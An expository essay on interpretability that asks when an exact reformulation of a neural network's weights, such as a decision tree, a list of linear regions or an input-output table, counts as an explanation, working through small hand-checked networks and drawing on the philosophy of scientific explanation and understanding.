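# When a Faithful Reformulation of a Neural Network's Weights Counts as an Explanation

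## What does it mean to reformulate a network's weights?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a number, an image or a passage of text, into an output through many small calculations. The numbers that fix those calculations are the network's weights, or parameters. A training procedure adjusts them little by little until the outputs fit a large body of examples, and a big language model has billions of weights. Interpretability is the research field that tries to work out why trained networks behave as they do. Much of the work consists of rewriting the weights as another description of the same network, in the hope that it will be easier to understand. Some of these rewritings lose nothing, and it is still an open question when such a rewriting explains the network and when it only rearranges the same numbers.

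### A network small enough to work by hand

Neural networks are made of units called neurons, and those between the input and the output are called hidden neurons. Each hidden neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A forward pass is one run of an input through the network to the output.

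Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, works with a network that, in its smallest form, has one input x and two hidden neurons. The weights into the neurons are +1 and −1, and both weights out of them are +1, so the output is

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

On the input −3, the first neuron computes 1 × (−3) = −3, which ReLU turns into 0. The second computes −1 × (−3) = 3, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The output is 0 + 3 = 3. On the input 5, the neurons give 5 and 0, and the output is 5. The network computes the absolute value of its input.

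The four numbers (1, −1, 1, 1) describe this network completely, but there are other complete descriptions. One could list the neurons in the opposite order, or double the weight into the first neuron and halve the weight out of it, which changes two of the four numbers but leaves the outputs the same. One could also write a rule with two cases (if x is negative, return −x; otherwise return x), which is what converting a network into a decision tree does on a larger scale, or just write "the absolute value of x". Each of these is a reformulation, meaning a new description of a network derived from its weights. All of them are exact, or lossless, because the original function can be recovered from them without error.

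Describing the network as "the absolute value of x" seems more informative than swapping the order of its neurons, at least to a reader who knows what an absolute value is. Swapping the neurons seems to be just relabeling, since it rearranges what was given and doesn't help us answer any new question about why the network behaves as it does. Both reformulations are exact, so exactness can't explain the difference.

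### Three senses of "faithful"

Researchers call a good reformulation faithful, and they use the word for at least three different properties.

A description is functionally equivalent to a network if it gives the same output on every input, even if it computes that output differently. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms, which produce the same ordered list through quite different steps. The formula √(x²) is functionally equivalent to the two-neuron network, though the network never squares a number or takes a square root.

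A set of components is parameter-faithful if the components add up to the original weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) use the term in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* for their method of splitting a language model's weights into many simple parts. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that parameter faithfulness implies functional equivalence, but not the reverse. Parts that sum to the weights must reproduce the network's behaviour if all of them are included, but different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, the network with one weight doubled and another halved has the same outputs as the original, but its weights are (2, −1, ½, 1).

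A description is mechanistically faithful if it matches how the network computes its output, so that it stays right when someone changes or removes part of the network. If someone deletes the second hidden neuron, the network returns 0 for every negative input but still gets the positive ones right. A reader could predict this from the rule with two cases, because each case corresponds to one neuron, but not from the formula √(x²), which has no step that corresponds to the missing neuron.

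There is more than one way to make this last sense precise. Bushnaq and colleagues mark the components that matter for each input, and removing any combination of the others should then preserve the output. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that its values at each stage closely match those in the corresponding layer of the network. They contrast this with "behavioural" faithfulness, where only the outputs agree.

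Components can sum exactly to the weights and still get the mechanism wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a recipe for producing such cases, which is to invent a separate component for every input. Applied to the two-neuron network and the inputs 2 and −3, it could run as follows, with the two incoming weights written before the two outgoing ones:

- Component A is (0, 1, 0, 1). Alone, it returns 2 on the input 2.
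- Component B is (−1, 0, 1, 0). Alone, it returns 3 on the input −3.
- Component C is the remainder, (2, −2, 0, 0), which supposedly matters on neither input.

The three add up to (1, −1, 1, 1), as they should. Yet anyone who trusted them would conclude that the second neuron handles positive numbers and the first handles negative ones, which is backwards. The removal test exposes the error. If B and C are both irrelevant to the input 2, removing only B should not change the output, but A and C together return 0. On a real network, as Bushnaq and colleagues note, the recipe yields a giant lookup table of the training data, which one can write without looking inside the network.

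That case is contrived, but Olah shows something similar arising in ordinary training. He uses a wider version of the absolute-value network and a transcoder, which is a substitute trained to imitate part of a network while keeping few of its own units active at once. When a single input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a unit that responded specifically to that input and produced the whole answer for it. The original network does not treat that input specially. Olah presents the result as preliminary, and because a transcoder is an approximation, the result does not settle the question for exact reformulations. It does show that a substitute can match a network's outputs without matching its mechanism, even when nobody intends this. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in a toy model of Boolean logic, where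 the substitute replaces a calculation of several steps with a sum of one-step calculations and still matches the behaviour.

### Why the puzzle arises for networks

In most of the natural sciences, when an explanation is missing, data is missing too. A neuroscientist can record only some of the neurons in a brain, with limited control over which ones, and for a limited number of stimuli. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* contrasts this with artificial networks, where researchers can record every neuron without noise, on as many inputs as they like, and know both the wiring diagram and the strength of each connection.

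Ayonrinde and Jaburi call interpretability a "strange science" for this reason. Its objects are formal, its experiments repeat perfectly, and a researcher can intervene at any point in the computation to any precision. They compare the researcher to a physicist who knows the fundamental particles and forces perfectly and can move each atom at will. To identify what is still missing, they borrow three levels of analysis from the vision scientist David Marr: what a system computes and why, which algorithm it uses, and how physical or mathematical machinery carries out that algorithm. For a neural network, researchers have almost everything about the third level from the start, but they still have to find the algorithm.

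Size is only part of the difficulty. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, has published a collection of tiny networks called *AlgZoo*. One has 432 weights and finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC's researchers put substantial effort into this network but did not fully understand it. The largest one they believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (August 2026), Hilton still described such networks as remarkably challenging to interpret fully.

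Nobody has a list of a network's outputs on every possible input, since there are usually far too many inputs to run. But we can compute the output for any particular input. ARC's researchers want another way to express facts that the 432 numbers already determine, and a better instrument would not give them that.

### Explanation and understanding

The idea that a complete and accurate description may explain nothing is older than neural networks. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *The Logic of Explanation*, took scientific explanation to answer "why?" and not just "what?". One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water, whose column drops for a moment and then rises. A record of the column's height at every instant would be perfectly accurate but wouldn't explain the drop. The column drops because the glass warms first and expands, which makes more room for the mercury.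 It then rises because the mercury warms and expands more than the glass did. Later theories of explanation disagree with Hempel and Oppenheim about a great deal but keep this contrast between description and explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* illustrates it with a species entry in a bird guidebook, which can be entirely correct and still be "merely descriptive".

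An explanation is an answer to a why-question, while understanding is the state of a person who grasps that answer. An explanation can exist without anyone understanding it, for example in a file that nobody opens. A person can also feel that they understand something because of a bad explanation, as believers in conspiracy theories do. Many philosophers therefore look for understanding in what a person can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of a car mechanic who understands engines, and who can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the rest.

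Philosophers disagree about how much knowing why something happened differs from understanding why. Bradford Skow argues that someone can know why a piece of litmus paper turned red (it had been in acid) without understanding why, if they don't know how acid turns the paper red. Stephen Grimm replies that this standard is too strict, because people chopping onions understand why their eyes are watering, though few could describe the mechanism. Kareem Khalifa holds that understanding is simply knowledge of a correct explanation, which would leave little need for a separate theory of understanding.

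The same gap can appear with the two-neuron network. Someone who has heard that the second neuron handles negative numbers knows a reason why −3 gives 3. If they cannot work out that changing the weight from −1 to −2 would make the output 6, we would naturally say that they have part of an explanation but little understanding. So a judgement about a reformulation may concern the description itself or how well its readers understand the network, and the two judgements may differ.

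### What is to be explained

Hempel and Oppenheim also supplied the standard word for what an explanation explains, the explanandum. They used it for the sentence that describes the phenomenon, but most later writers use it for the fact itself. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023), a critique of explainable AI research, attributes much of the field's confusion to studies that leave their explanandum unclear.

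Even a question about one output can be ambiguous. Bas van Fraassen, whose account the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, observed that a why-question usually implies a contrast. "Why is this conductor warped?" may mean why this conductor rather than that one, or why now rather than before, and a good answer to one version may not answer the other. Similarly, "Why did the network return 3?" may mean why it returned 3 rather than −3, or rather than the output it gave before training.

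*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate explainable AI, distinguishes local explanations, which concern a single prediction, from global explanations, which concern the whole model. The same reformulation can work well as one kind and badly as the other. One example is the arithmetic of the forward pass on −3, written out line by line.

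It explains quite well why the network returned 3 and not −3: the second neuron multiplies the input by −1, which reverses the sign. It does not explain the network's accuracy, because one input is no evidence about the rest. Explaining the accuracy also requires the fact that the two neurons split the number line at zero, and each outputs the input's size on its own side and zero on the other.

Suppose the training examples all lay between −1 and 1, and the network is also right at 1,000. A table of the training examples can't explain why the network is right at 1,000. It is right because each neuron responds in a straight line with a slope of exactly 1, and the line continues past the last example. If training had settled on a slope of 1.01, the error would have been at most 0.01 on the training examples but 10 at 1,000.

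Researchers choose different targets from among these, sometimes without saying so. ARC wants to explain why a network has high accuracy on random inputs from a stated distribution. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to explain how a network generalises, that is, how it handles inputs that were not in its training data. Bushnaq and colleagues start with single inputs and hope to combine the results into an account of the whole network, which is why they insist on the removal test. A claim that a reformulation is explanatory is incomplete unless it states what the reformulation explains.

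### Four proposed criteria

Four proposed criteria for telling an explanation from a relabeling recur in this literature. Under the compression criterion, a reformulation counts as an explanation if it takes fewer bits to state than the description it replaces. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect this idea with the view that to understand data is to find its regularities. The second criterion, simulatability, is the degree to which a person can work out the network's output from the description in reasonable time. The third, success at intervening, is met when someone changes part of the network and gets the result the description led them to expect. The philosopher James Woodward's theory likewise ties explanation to information that is useful for manipulation and control. The fourth, improved human prediction, measures how much better people forecast the network's behaviour with the description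 than without it. *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2019) quotes a forerunner of this criterion, a 2017 definition of interpretability as how consistently a human can predict a model's result.

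## Can an exact reformulation explain nothing?

An exact reformulation can explain nothing, and a network with ten weights is enough to show how. ARC studied a trained network of the same shape, then built this one by hand to find the second-largest of two numbers, which is the smaller one. The network is small enough that we can rewrite it exactly in several ways and check which questions each rewriting helps us answer.

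### A network with ten weights

The network is recurrent, meaning it reads its inputs one at a time and applies the same weights at every step. It has two hidden neurons, P and Q. Both start at zero, and each carries its value over from one step to the next.

The input reaches P with weight +1 and Q with weight −1. Each neuron also receives its own previous value with weight −1 and the other neuron's previous value with weight +1. At the end, the first output is P minus Q and the second is Q minus P, which accounts for the last four weights. The position with the larger output is the network's answer. If the two input numbers are x₀ and x₁, the whole computation is:

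- Step one: P₁ = ReLU(x₀) and Q₁ = ReLU(−x₀)
- Step two: P₂ = ReLU(x₁ − P₁ + Q₁) and Q₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + P₁ − Q₁)
- Outputs: P₂ − Q₂ and Q₂ − P₂

This simplifies because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z for every number z. If z is positive, the left side is z − 0 = z. If z is negative, it is 0 − (−z) = z. So P₁ − Q₁ = x₀, and step two becomes P₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and Q₂ = ReLU(x₀ − x₁). By the same identity, the outputs are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁.

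On the input (3, 5), step one gives P₁ = 3 and Q₁ = 0. In step two, P₂ = ReLU(5 − 3 + 0) = 2 and Q₂ = ReLU(−5 + 3 − 0) = 0. The outputs are 2 and −2. The first is larger, so the network picks the first position, which holds the 3.

### Four exact rewritings

Suppose we reorder the neurons, listing Q before P. The two input weights swap places and the four output weights change sign. The hidden weights stay the same because P's weights to itself and to Q equal Q's weights to itself and to P, respectively. Six of the ten weights change, but the computation is the same. A layer of 16 neurons has about 21 trillion such orderings, and we can't use any of them to answer a question about the network's behaviour that we couldn't answer with the others.

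We can rescale a neuron's value and divide its outgoing weights by the same positive number c without changing the network's outputs, because ReLU(cz) = c × ReLU(z). If we double P and quadruple Q, the input weights become +2 and −4, the output weights from P halve, and those from Q fall to a quarter. The neurons also feed each other, so the weight from P to Q becomes 2 and the weight from Q to P becomes ½. On (3, 5), P now goes from 6 to 4 while Q stays at 0, and the outputs are 2 and −2 as before.

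The new weights could even mislead someone into asking why Q responds twice as strongly as P, when the difference comes only from the factors we chose. ARC rescales in the opposite direction, bringing the input weights of trained networks to +1 or −1 before analysing them. This is useful, but it works the same way for any weights, so it cannot explain why one network succeeds where another fails.

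**Listing the linear regions.** A ReLU network divides its possible inputs into regions, and within each region its output follows a single linear formula. The boundaries lie where a neuron switches on or off. Leaving aside inputs exactly on a boundary, this network has four regions:

| Region | Active at step one | Active at step two | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ > 0 and x₁ > x₀ | P | P | x₁ − x₀, x₀ − x₁ |
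| x₀ > 0 and x₁ < x₀ | P | Q | x₁ − x₀, x₀ − x₁ |
| x₀ < 0 and x₁ > x₀ | Q | P | x₁ − x₀, x₀ − x₁ |
| x₀ < 0 and x₁ < x₀ | Q | Q | x₁ − x₀, x₀ − x₁ |

All four have the same formula. The list makes it harder to see why the network is accurate, because it splits one reason into four cases. The sign of x₀ affects which neuron produces the result, but not the result itself.

The list is more helpful for working out what would happen without Q. On (3, 5), Q is inactive at both steps, so deleting it changes nothing. On (5, 3), Q is active at step two, and without it both outputs are 0, so the network cannot choose. We could also calculate this from the weights, but the middle columns make it easy to see.

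Even the number of regions depends on a convention. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) points out that researchers use several non-equivalent definitions, which has caused confusion and minor errors. Our network has four regions if we count patterns of active neurons, but only one if we count the largest areas where a single formula holds.

The last rewriting, "it subtracts one input from the other", once in each direction, does explain the network's accuracy. The difference x₁ − x₀ is positive exactly when x₀ is the smaller number, so the network is right on every pair of unequal numbers, including untested pairs. We can also use this rewriting to predict other behavior. Adding 100 to both inputs will leave the outputs unchanged, two equal inputs will produce a tie, and a very close pair will produce outputs so near zero that a small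 disturbance could reverse the answer.

But this sentence doesn't mention any neurons, so nobody could work out from it what deleting Q would do. The rewriting that best explains the accuracy therefore doesn't help with the deletion, while the list of regions helps with the deletion but not the accuracy. Reordering and rescaling help with neither, and are only relabelings.

### From a network to a decision tree

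Large networks have exact rewritings of the same kind, and some researchers have made strong claims for them. The best known is the decision tree, a set of tests arranged like a flow chart. An input starts at the top node, follows a branch according to the result of each test, and ends at a leaf, which gives the output. Small trees have a reputation for being easy to interpret because a person can retrace every decision.

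*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) argues that any network of piecewise linear neurons, such as ReLUs, is exactly equivalent to a decision tree. It concludes that networks are "interpretable by design" and that the idea of them as black boxes is obsolete. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves the equivalence for feedforward ReLU networks, in which values pass in one direction only, but notes that finding and storing all the regions is difficult.

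The conversion goes as follows:

1. Take the first neuron in the first hidden layer. It is on if its weighted sum is positive and off otherwise. The top node of the tree tests which of these is the case.
2. Under each branch, add a test for the next neuron, and carry on to the end of the layer. Each path through the tree now fixes which neurons in the layer are on.
3. Along any one path, the layer now does nothing but multiply and add. This means that we can combine its weights with those of the next layer, and write each sum in the next layer directly in terms of the original inputs.
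4. Test the neurons of the next layer using these combined weights, which differ from path to path. Repeat for any further layers.
5. At the leaf, the state of every neuron is fixed and the output is one linear formula.

For a network with two hidden layers and weight matrices W₀, W₁ and W₂, the formula at a leaf is W₂A₂W₁A₁W₀ times the input. The matrices A₁ and A₂ have a 1 on the diagonal for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off. (Most networks also add a constant to each sum, and the conversion carries these constants along.)

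We can apply this to the ten-weight network by treating its two steps as two layers. The four tests are whether x₀, −x₀, x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁ are positive. Four yes-or-no tests give 16 leaves, but most of them require something impossible, such as x₀ and −x₀ both being positive. Apart from ties, inputs reach only four leaves, the four regions in the table above. Since all four have the same formula, we could merge them into a tree with one leaf and no tests, which would just be the original subtraction.

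The tree also inherits some of the arbitrariness of the weights. Rescaling the weights doesn't change the tree, because 2x₀ is positive whenever x₀ is. But if the neurons were reordered so that Q came first, the top node would test −x₀ instead of x₀. The order of the tests in a converted tree could therefore reflect only the order in which a programmer happened to store the neurons. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) discusses trees that differ in form but make the same prediction on every input. Such duplicates can make up a large share of a collection of good trees, and they distort any measure of how important each input is across the collection.

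### Why each node tests a mixture of inputs

Textbook decision trees usually test one input at a time, such as whether a petal is longer than 2.5 cm. In a converted tree, each test uses a neuron's weighted sum, which may include every input. Researchers call such trees multivariate.

No simpler reformulation would be exact. On a graph with axes x₀ and x₁, the boundary between x₁ > x₀ and x₁ < x₀ is a diagonal line. A test of a single input can only produce a vertical or horizontal boundary, so a tree of such tests could only approximate the diagonal with a finer and finer staircase. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass, 2020) notes that any slanted boundary would take an infinite number of such rules.

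The mixtures make the tree much less appealing. A botanist can make sense of a test on petal length much more easily than a test on, say, 0.8 times the petal length minus 1.3 times the sepal width plus two more terms. The mixtures are especially hard to interpret deep in the tree, where each weight combines the weights of several layers.

### How large the trees become

Each hidden neuron adds a level to the tree, and each level can double the number of branches. Aytekin notes that a first layer with 64 units gives at least 2⁶⁴ branches. Many of these are impossible because their conditions contradict each other, and Nguyen and colleagues delete them. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) never build the impossible branches. They prove that, for a fixed number of inputs, outputs and layers,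 their trees grow only polynomially with the network's width.

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents RENTT, a method that builds only the branches that inputs in a given dataset use. One network in the paper has hidden layers of 8 and 4 neurons and classifies iris flowers into three species from four measurements. Its tree has 114 nodes, and the network and the tree are both right 77% of the time. Another network, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, predicts which of seven types of forest covers a patch of land in the Rocky Mountains. Its tree has 7,638,684 nodes, and the network and the tree are both right 88% of the time.

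That is about thirteen nodes for every patch of land in the dataset, even though the network has fewer than 6,000 weights. To follow a single decision, a person might have to work through 96 tests, each a sum over up to 54 features. This is about as much arithmetic as running the network.

Monke and colleagues also trained a network of the smaller size to compute 4x + y + 0.001z, where x, y and z are inputs. The resulting tree has 48 nodes. The tree for a network trained on the absolute value function, which needs only two cases, has 39 nodes. As with the ten-weight network, a tree can have many branches because the network has many neurons, even if the network computes a simple function.

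Pruned RENTT trees are also exact only in a limited sense, because they are not functionally equivalent to the network on inputs outside the training and test data. A new input may activate a combination of neurons that never occurred in that data, and the tree then has no branch for it. Adding the branch requires the original network.

Converting a network faster does not make the result easier to understand. Monke and colleagues estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would take around 6 × 10⁴⁹ years with the method of Nguyen and colleagues, and between 3 and 30 minutes with RENTT. They still describe the resulting trees as "too complex to understand" directly, and propose using them to derive simpler explanations.

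### What exact feature importance establishes

Their main proposal is feature importance, a score for how much each input feature contributed to an output. Popular methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate these scores by altering the inputs and observing how the output changes. With an exact tree, the scores can be calculated directly by finding the leaf that an input reaches and multiplying each feature by its weight in that leaf's formula. These scores and the formula's constant add up exactly to the output, before any final function that the network applies to it.

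On the input (3, 5), the formula for the ten-weight network's first output is x₁ − x₀, so the 3 contributes −3 and the 5 contributes +5, for a total of 2. For the trained absolute-value network, Monke and colleagues recovered the correct weights, −1 for negative inputs and +1 for positive ones, while LIME's scores formed plateaus that depended on its settings.

Monke and colleagues also ran the standard methods, LIME and SHAP, on both the network and its tree. These methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, so two models with the same outputs should get about the same scores. On classification tasks, the scores differed by between 14% and 277% of their average size. Monke and colleagues suggest that small averages may inflate these percentages. The pruning could also contribute, because the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP rely on may need branches that the tree lacks. The comparison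 is a good reason to be careful with estimated scores, but it doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from the methods.

The exact scores improve on the bare weights because they measure how the output for a particular decision would respond to a small change in each feature. There are three limits on what this establishes, though.

We can get the formula at a leaf without the tree by running the network once, noting which neurons are on, and multiplying out the weights. Monke and colleagues cite earlier work that obtained exact local formulas this way. The other seven million nodes of the forest tree play no part in explaining one patch.

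The formula also holds only within its region. If a feature changes enough to switch a neuron on or off, a different formula applies, and the scores don't show how close the input is to that point. (One could calculate the distance to the nearest boundary, which Monke and colleagues list as future work.) The scores for one patch of forest also don't explain why the network is right on 88% of patches.

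Finally, the scores are exact for one choice of starting point. They are calculated relative to zero, whereas SHAP's are calculated relative to an average input. If the average pair were (4, 4), SHAP would credit both the 3 and the 5 with +1, since each makes the difference x₁ − x₀ one higher than a 4 would. Both calculations are correct. Monke and colleagues call their scores the "ground truth", but they acknowledge that people interpret importance in different ways and that a comparison can favour one's preferred interpretation. In their simplest examples, most of the gap between their scores and SHAP's came from the different starting points.

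### Other uses for an exact tree

A tree can be useful for other reasons. Aytekin converted a small network trained to imitate y = x² into a tree, then removed impossible branches, which reduced it from 16 leaves to 5. The tree's boundaries were not symmetrical around zero, which showed that the network had missed the function's symmetry. This would have been difficult to spot in the weights. RENTT trees also record how many training examples reached each branch, so readers can find regions where the network had little training data.

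An exact reformulation can also be useful without a person reading it. Chang and colleagues converted networks that control simple simulated machines into decision trees, then used a program to check whether each controller would always reach its goal. Checking the tree was up to 21 times faster than checking the network when the task was to drive an underpowered car up a hill, and up to twice as fast when it was to balance a pole on a cart. The trees are easier to check because their tests refer only to the inputs, so the program doesn't need a separate variable for every hidden neuron.

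A successful check shows that the car will reach the top from every starting point in the range, but not what the controller does to get it there. The tree may not make this obvious either. In a small example from Chang and colleagues, the controller chooses action 3 if one input is above 0.001 and action 1 otherwise. The tree has three leaves, two of which lead to action 1, because it first tests whether the input is above zero. This extra test is there only because the network's one hidden neuron switches on at zero.

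Ordinary decision trees have a similar problem. *On Explaining Decision Trees* shows that the path to a decision can be arbitrarily longer than a minimal reason for it, which is a set of feature values that guarantees the prediction but would not if any value were removed. So a person may follow every test on a path and still not learn which ones mattered. In *Explaining Multivariate Decision Trees*, Carbonnel, Cooper and colleagues find that whether a computer can find a minimal reason efficiently for a multivariate tree depends on the kinds of test the tree uses.

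All this counts against the claim that networks are interpretable because they are equivalent to trees. Equivalence runs in both directions, so one could equally conclude that some trees are as opaque as networks. Lee and Jaakkola (2019) used the equivalence in the other direction in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, where they trained networks as a compact way to represent trees, with M neurons for a tree of 2^M leaves. Nguyen and colleagues describe interpretation as turning information into a form that "provides a better understanding for a specific group of users", so by their standard a conversion is an interpretation only if it has improved some group's understanding.

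### The full input-output table

If we keep dividing the regions of a tree until each contains a single input, we get a table that lists every possible input with its output. The ten-weight network accepts any two numbers, so its full table would be infinite. If we allow only whole numbers from 1 to 10, the table has 100 rows, one of which lists the input (3, 5) with the outputs 2 and −2.

Within that range, the table gives the network's exact output for every input. Checking its rows proves that the network is right on all 90 pairs of unequal numbers, but each row has to be checked separately, and no row gives a reason to expect the next one to be right. Like the table of training examples for the absolute-value network, it can't be used to predict the output for inputs it doesn't list, such as (11, 12), whereas any leaf of the tree has a formula that covers infinitely many inputs. The table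 also has no parts that correspond to P and Q.

Tables also soon become too large to write down. The table for a network with n yes-or-no inputs has 2ⁿ rows, which for 54 inputs is about 18 quadrillion. *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks* (2026) describes a method that feeds every combination of inputs to a network, so it works only when n is small. It then extracts logical expressions from the results to show how the inputs interact.

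The pattern in a very small table can be easy to see. The table for "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, has four rows, and many readers will see the pattern immediately. With 100 rows it takes longer, but a patient reader of our table might eventually notice that the first output is always the second number minus the first. That reader would then understand something new about the network, even though every row was already in front of them.

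## What can a reformulation add if it states no new fact?

Whatever an exact reformulation shows us already followed from the weights, just as the pattern followed from the table. Such a reformulation may therefore seem to offer only new words for old facts, and philosophers have a stock example of an explanation that does just that.

### The dormitive virtue

In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), examiners ask a candidate for a medical degree why opium puts people to sleep. The candidate answers that opium has a dormitive virtue, whose nature is to make the senses drowsy, and the examiners applaud. A dormitive virtue is a power to cause sleep, so the candidate has said only that opium causes sleep because it has the power to do so.

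The answer is true and slightly informative. People often took opium dissolved in alcohol, and the answer implies that the opium makes them sleepy even without the alcohol. But we know nothing about the virtue except the effect it is supposed to explain, so nobody could use it to work out which other substances cause sleep, or how to wake someone who has taken too much. The modern answer is that opium contains morphine, which activates particular receptors on nerve cells. This suggests that other substances that activate those receptors will also cause drowsiness, and that a drug that blocks the receptors will reverse the drowsiness. Naloxone, the standard emergency treatment for an opioid overdose, works by blocking them.

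A label on part of a network can be just as empty. Suppose someone circles neurons P and Q in the ten-weight network and says the network picks the smaller number because it contains a "smaller-number circuit". If the only evidence for the circuit is that the network picks the smaller number, the label is a dormitive virtue, since it only restates what the network does. "It subtracts one input from the other" is a better answer because subtracting is different from picking the smaller number, and we can use the subtraction to predict more than which number the network picks.

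But nobody could have deduced morphine's existence from the fact that opium causes sleep, whereas the subtraction follows from the ten weights by algebra. So the dormitive virtue can't be a bad explanation simply because it adds no new fact, or the subtraction would be equally bad.

### Why deducing an output is too cheap

Hempel and Oppenheim's account of explanation excludes the dormitive virtue for a different reason. They held that an explanation is a deductive argument whose conclusion describes what is being explained. The premises must be true and must include at least one general law that the argument needs, usually along with particular circumstances. In the thermometer example, the laws describe how heat spreads and how glass and mercury expand, and the circumstance is that someone plunged the thermometer into hot water. Together they imply that the column will drop and then rise.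 "Whatever has the power to cause sleep causes sleep" is true by definition, so it isn't a law in the required sense.

A forward pass has nearly the form that Hempel and Oppenheim required of an explanation. The general premise is the rule that gives the ten-weight network's outputs for any two inputs. The circumstance is that the inputs are 3 and 5, and it follows that the outputs are 2 and −2. The rule holds for every possible input, including those that nobody will ever try, so it can support an explanation much as a law does, although one could object that it describes a single network and is not a law of nature.

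Writing down the arithmetic that produced a network's output is not enough to explain that output. If it were, anyone with the weights could explain any output by running the network once, and ARC's network with 432 weights, which its researchers could not fully understand, would have needed no research. The arithmetic also has the same form whether the network's answer is right or wrong, so it can't explain why ARC's network is usually right.

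We can also deduce a fact from things that don't explain it. Philosophers' usual example is a flagpole. We can deduce its height from the length of its shadow and the position of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Similarly, if the ten-weight network's first output is 2 and its second input is 5, we can deduce that its first input was 3, but the output doesn't explain why someone typed a 3.

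Hempel and Oppenheim raised another difficulty themselves, in a footnote. We can deduce Kepler's laws of planetary motion from a statement that combines them with Boyle's law of gases. Hempel and Oppenheim considered this a pointless explanation of Kepler's laws but had no rule to exclude it. Deducing the ten-weight network's accuracy from its 100-row table is pointless in the same way, because the table already contains all the correct answers.

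Even when a deduction explains something, Hempel's account gives no reason to prefer one version of it to another. In *Symmetry and Reformulation* (2022), the philosopher Josh Hunt shows this with an old puzzle. Two trains start 50 miles apart and travel towards each other at 25 miles per hour, while a bird flies back and forth between them at 100 miles per hour. How far does the bird fly before the trains meet?

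The hard method is to add up the bird's trips. On the first trip, the bird and the oncoming train approach each other at 125 miles per hour, so they meet after 0.4 hours, when the bird has flown 40 miles. The trains are then 30 miles apart, so the next trip is 24 miles. Each trip is 0.6 times as long as the one before, and the infinite sum 40 + 24 + 14.4 + … is 100 miles. The easy method is to notice that the trains meet after one hour, in which the bird flies 100 miles.

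Both methods use the same law, that distance equals speed times time, and the same starting conditions. Hunt notes that they are therefore equally explanatory on Hempel's account. But someone who knows only the hard method has missed that the bird's turning points don't matter.

### Explanationism and conceptualism

Philosophers disagree about what that person has missed. *Understanding & Equivalent Reformulations* (Hunt, 2020) uses the name explanationism for the view that two people's understanding of why something happens can differ in an important way only if they know different explanations. Those explanations consist of facts about things such as causes, laws and mechanisms. Kareem Khalifa has defended this view in the most detail. If two people know the same explanatory facts but one uses a neater method, an explanationist would put the difference down to skill or convenience.

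Hunt's own view, conceptualism, is that a reformulation can also improve understanding by changing what we need to know, or what it is enough to know, to solve a problem. Hunt calls facts about what is needed or enough "epistemic dependence relations". For example, to solve the bird puzzle, it is enough to know the bird's speed and how long it flies. Knowing which number is smaller is enough to predict which one the ten-weight network will pick, so we don't need the values of P and Q, or even the sign of the first number.

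If a reformulation leaves all these relations unchanged, Hunt classes it as a trivial notational variant. The test is whether people using the two versions should make the same inferences at each step, apart from the different symbols. Listing Q before P is trivial by this test, because every line of one forward pass has an exact counterpart in the other.

### Two ways to explain a split in energy

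Hunt's most detailed argument against explanationism concerns a problem in chemistry. A nickel ion has five outer orbitals, which are states that its electrons can occupy, and in an isolated ion all five have the same energy. In the compound nickel hexahydrate, six water molecules surround the ion, two on each of three perpendicular axes. The orbitals split into two energy levels, one with three orbitals and one with two. Electrons jumping between these levels help give the compound its green colour. The problem is to explain why there are two levels, and why one has three orbitals and the other has two.

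Chemists can answer by calculating the five orbitals' energies and counting how many are equal. They treat the electric field of the water molecules as a small disturbance, write its effect on the orbitals as a grid of 25 numbers, and solve an equation to find the energies. Three of the energies are −⅖Δ and two are +⅗Δ, measured from their average, where Δ is the gap between the levels.

They can also use the symmetry of the arrangement. A quarter turn around any of the three axes swaps the other two and leaves the arrangement of water molecules looking the same. Three of the orbitals differ only in which pair of axes they lie between. These turns can carry any one of them into any other, so all three must have the same energy. A similar argument applies to the remaining two orbitals. No turn carries an orbital from one group into the other, so symmetry doesn't force the two groups to have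 the same energy. Group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, generalizes this argument to give the number of energy levels and the number of orbitals at each level, without any energy calculations.

Hunt, in *Epistemic Dependence & Understanding*, argues from three premises:

1. Both methods explain the split. Many established accounts of explanation support this, including James Woodward's, which requires an explanation to show what would have happened under other conditions.
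2. Both methods rely on the same fact about the world, which is how the water molecules are arranged around the ion.
3. The methods nevertheless provide different understandings of the split. In the calculation, the number of levels is a by-product of the energies. The symmetry argument shows that we don't need the energies, or the charges and distances that determine them.

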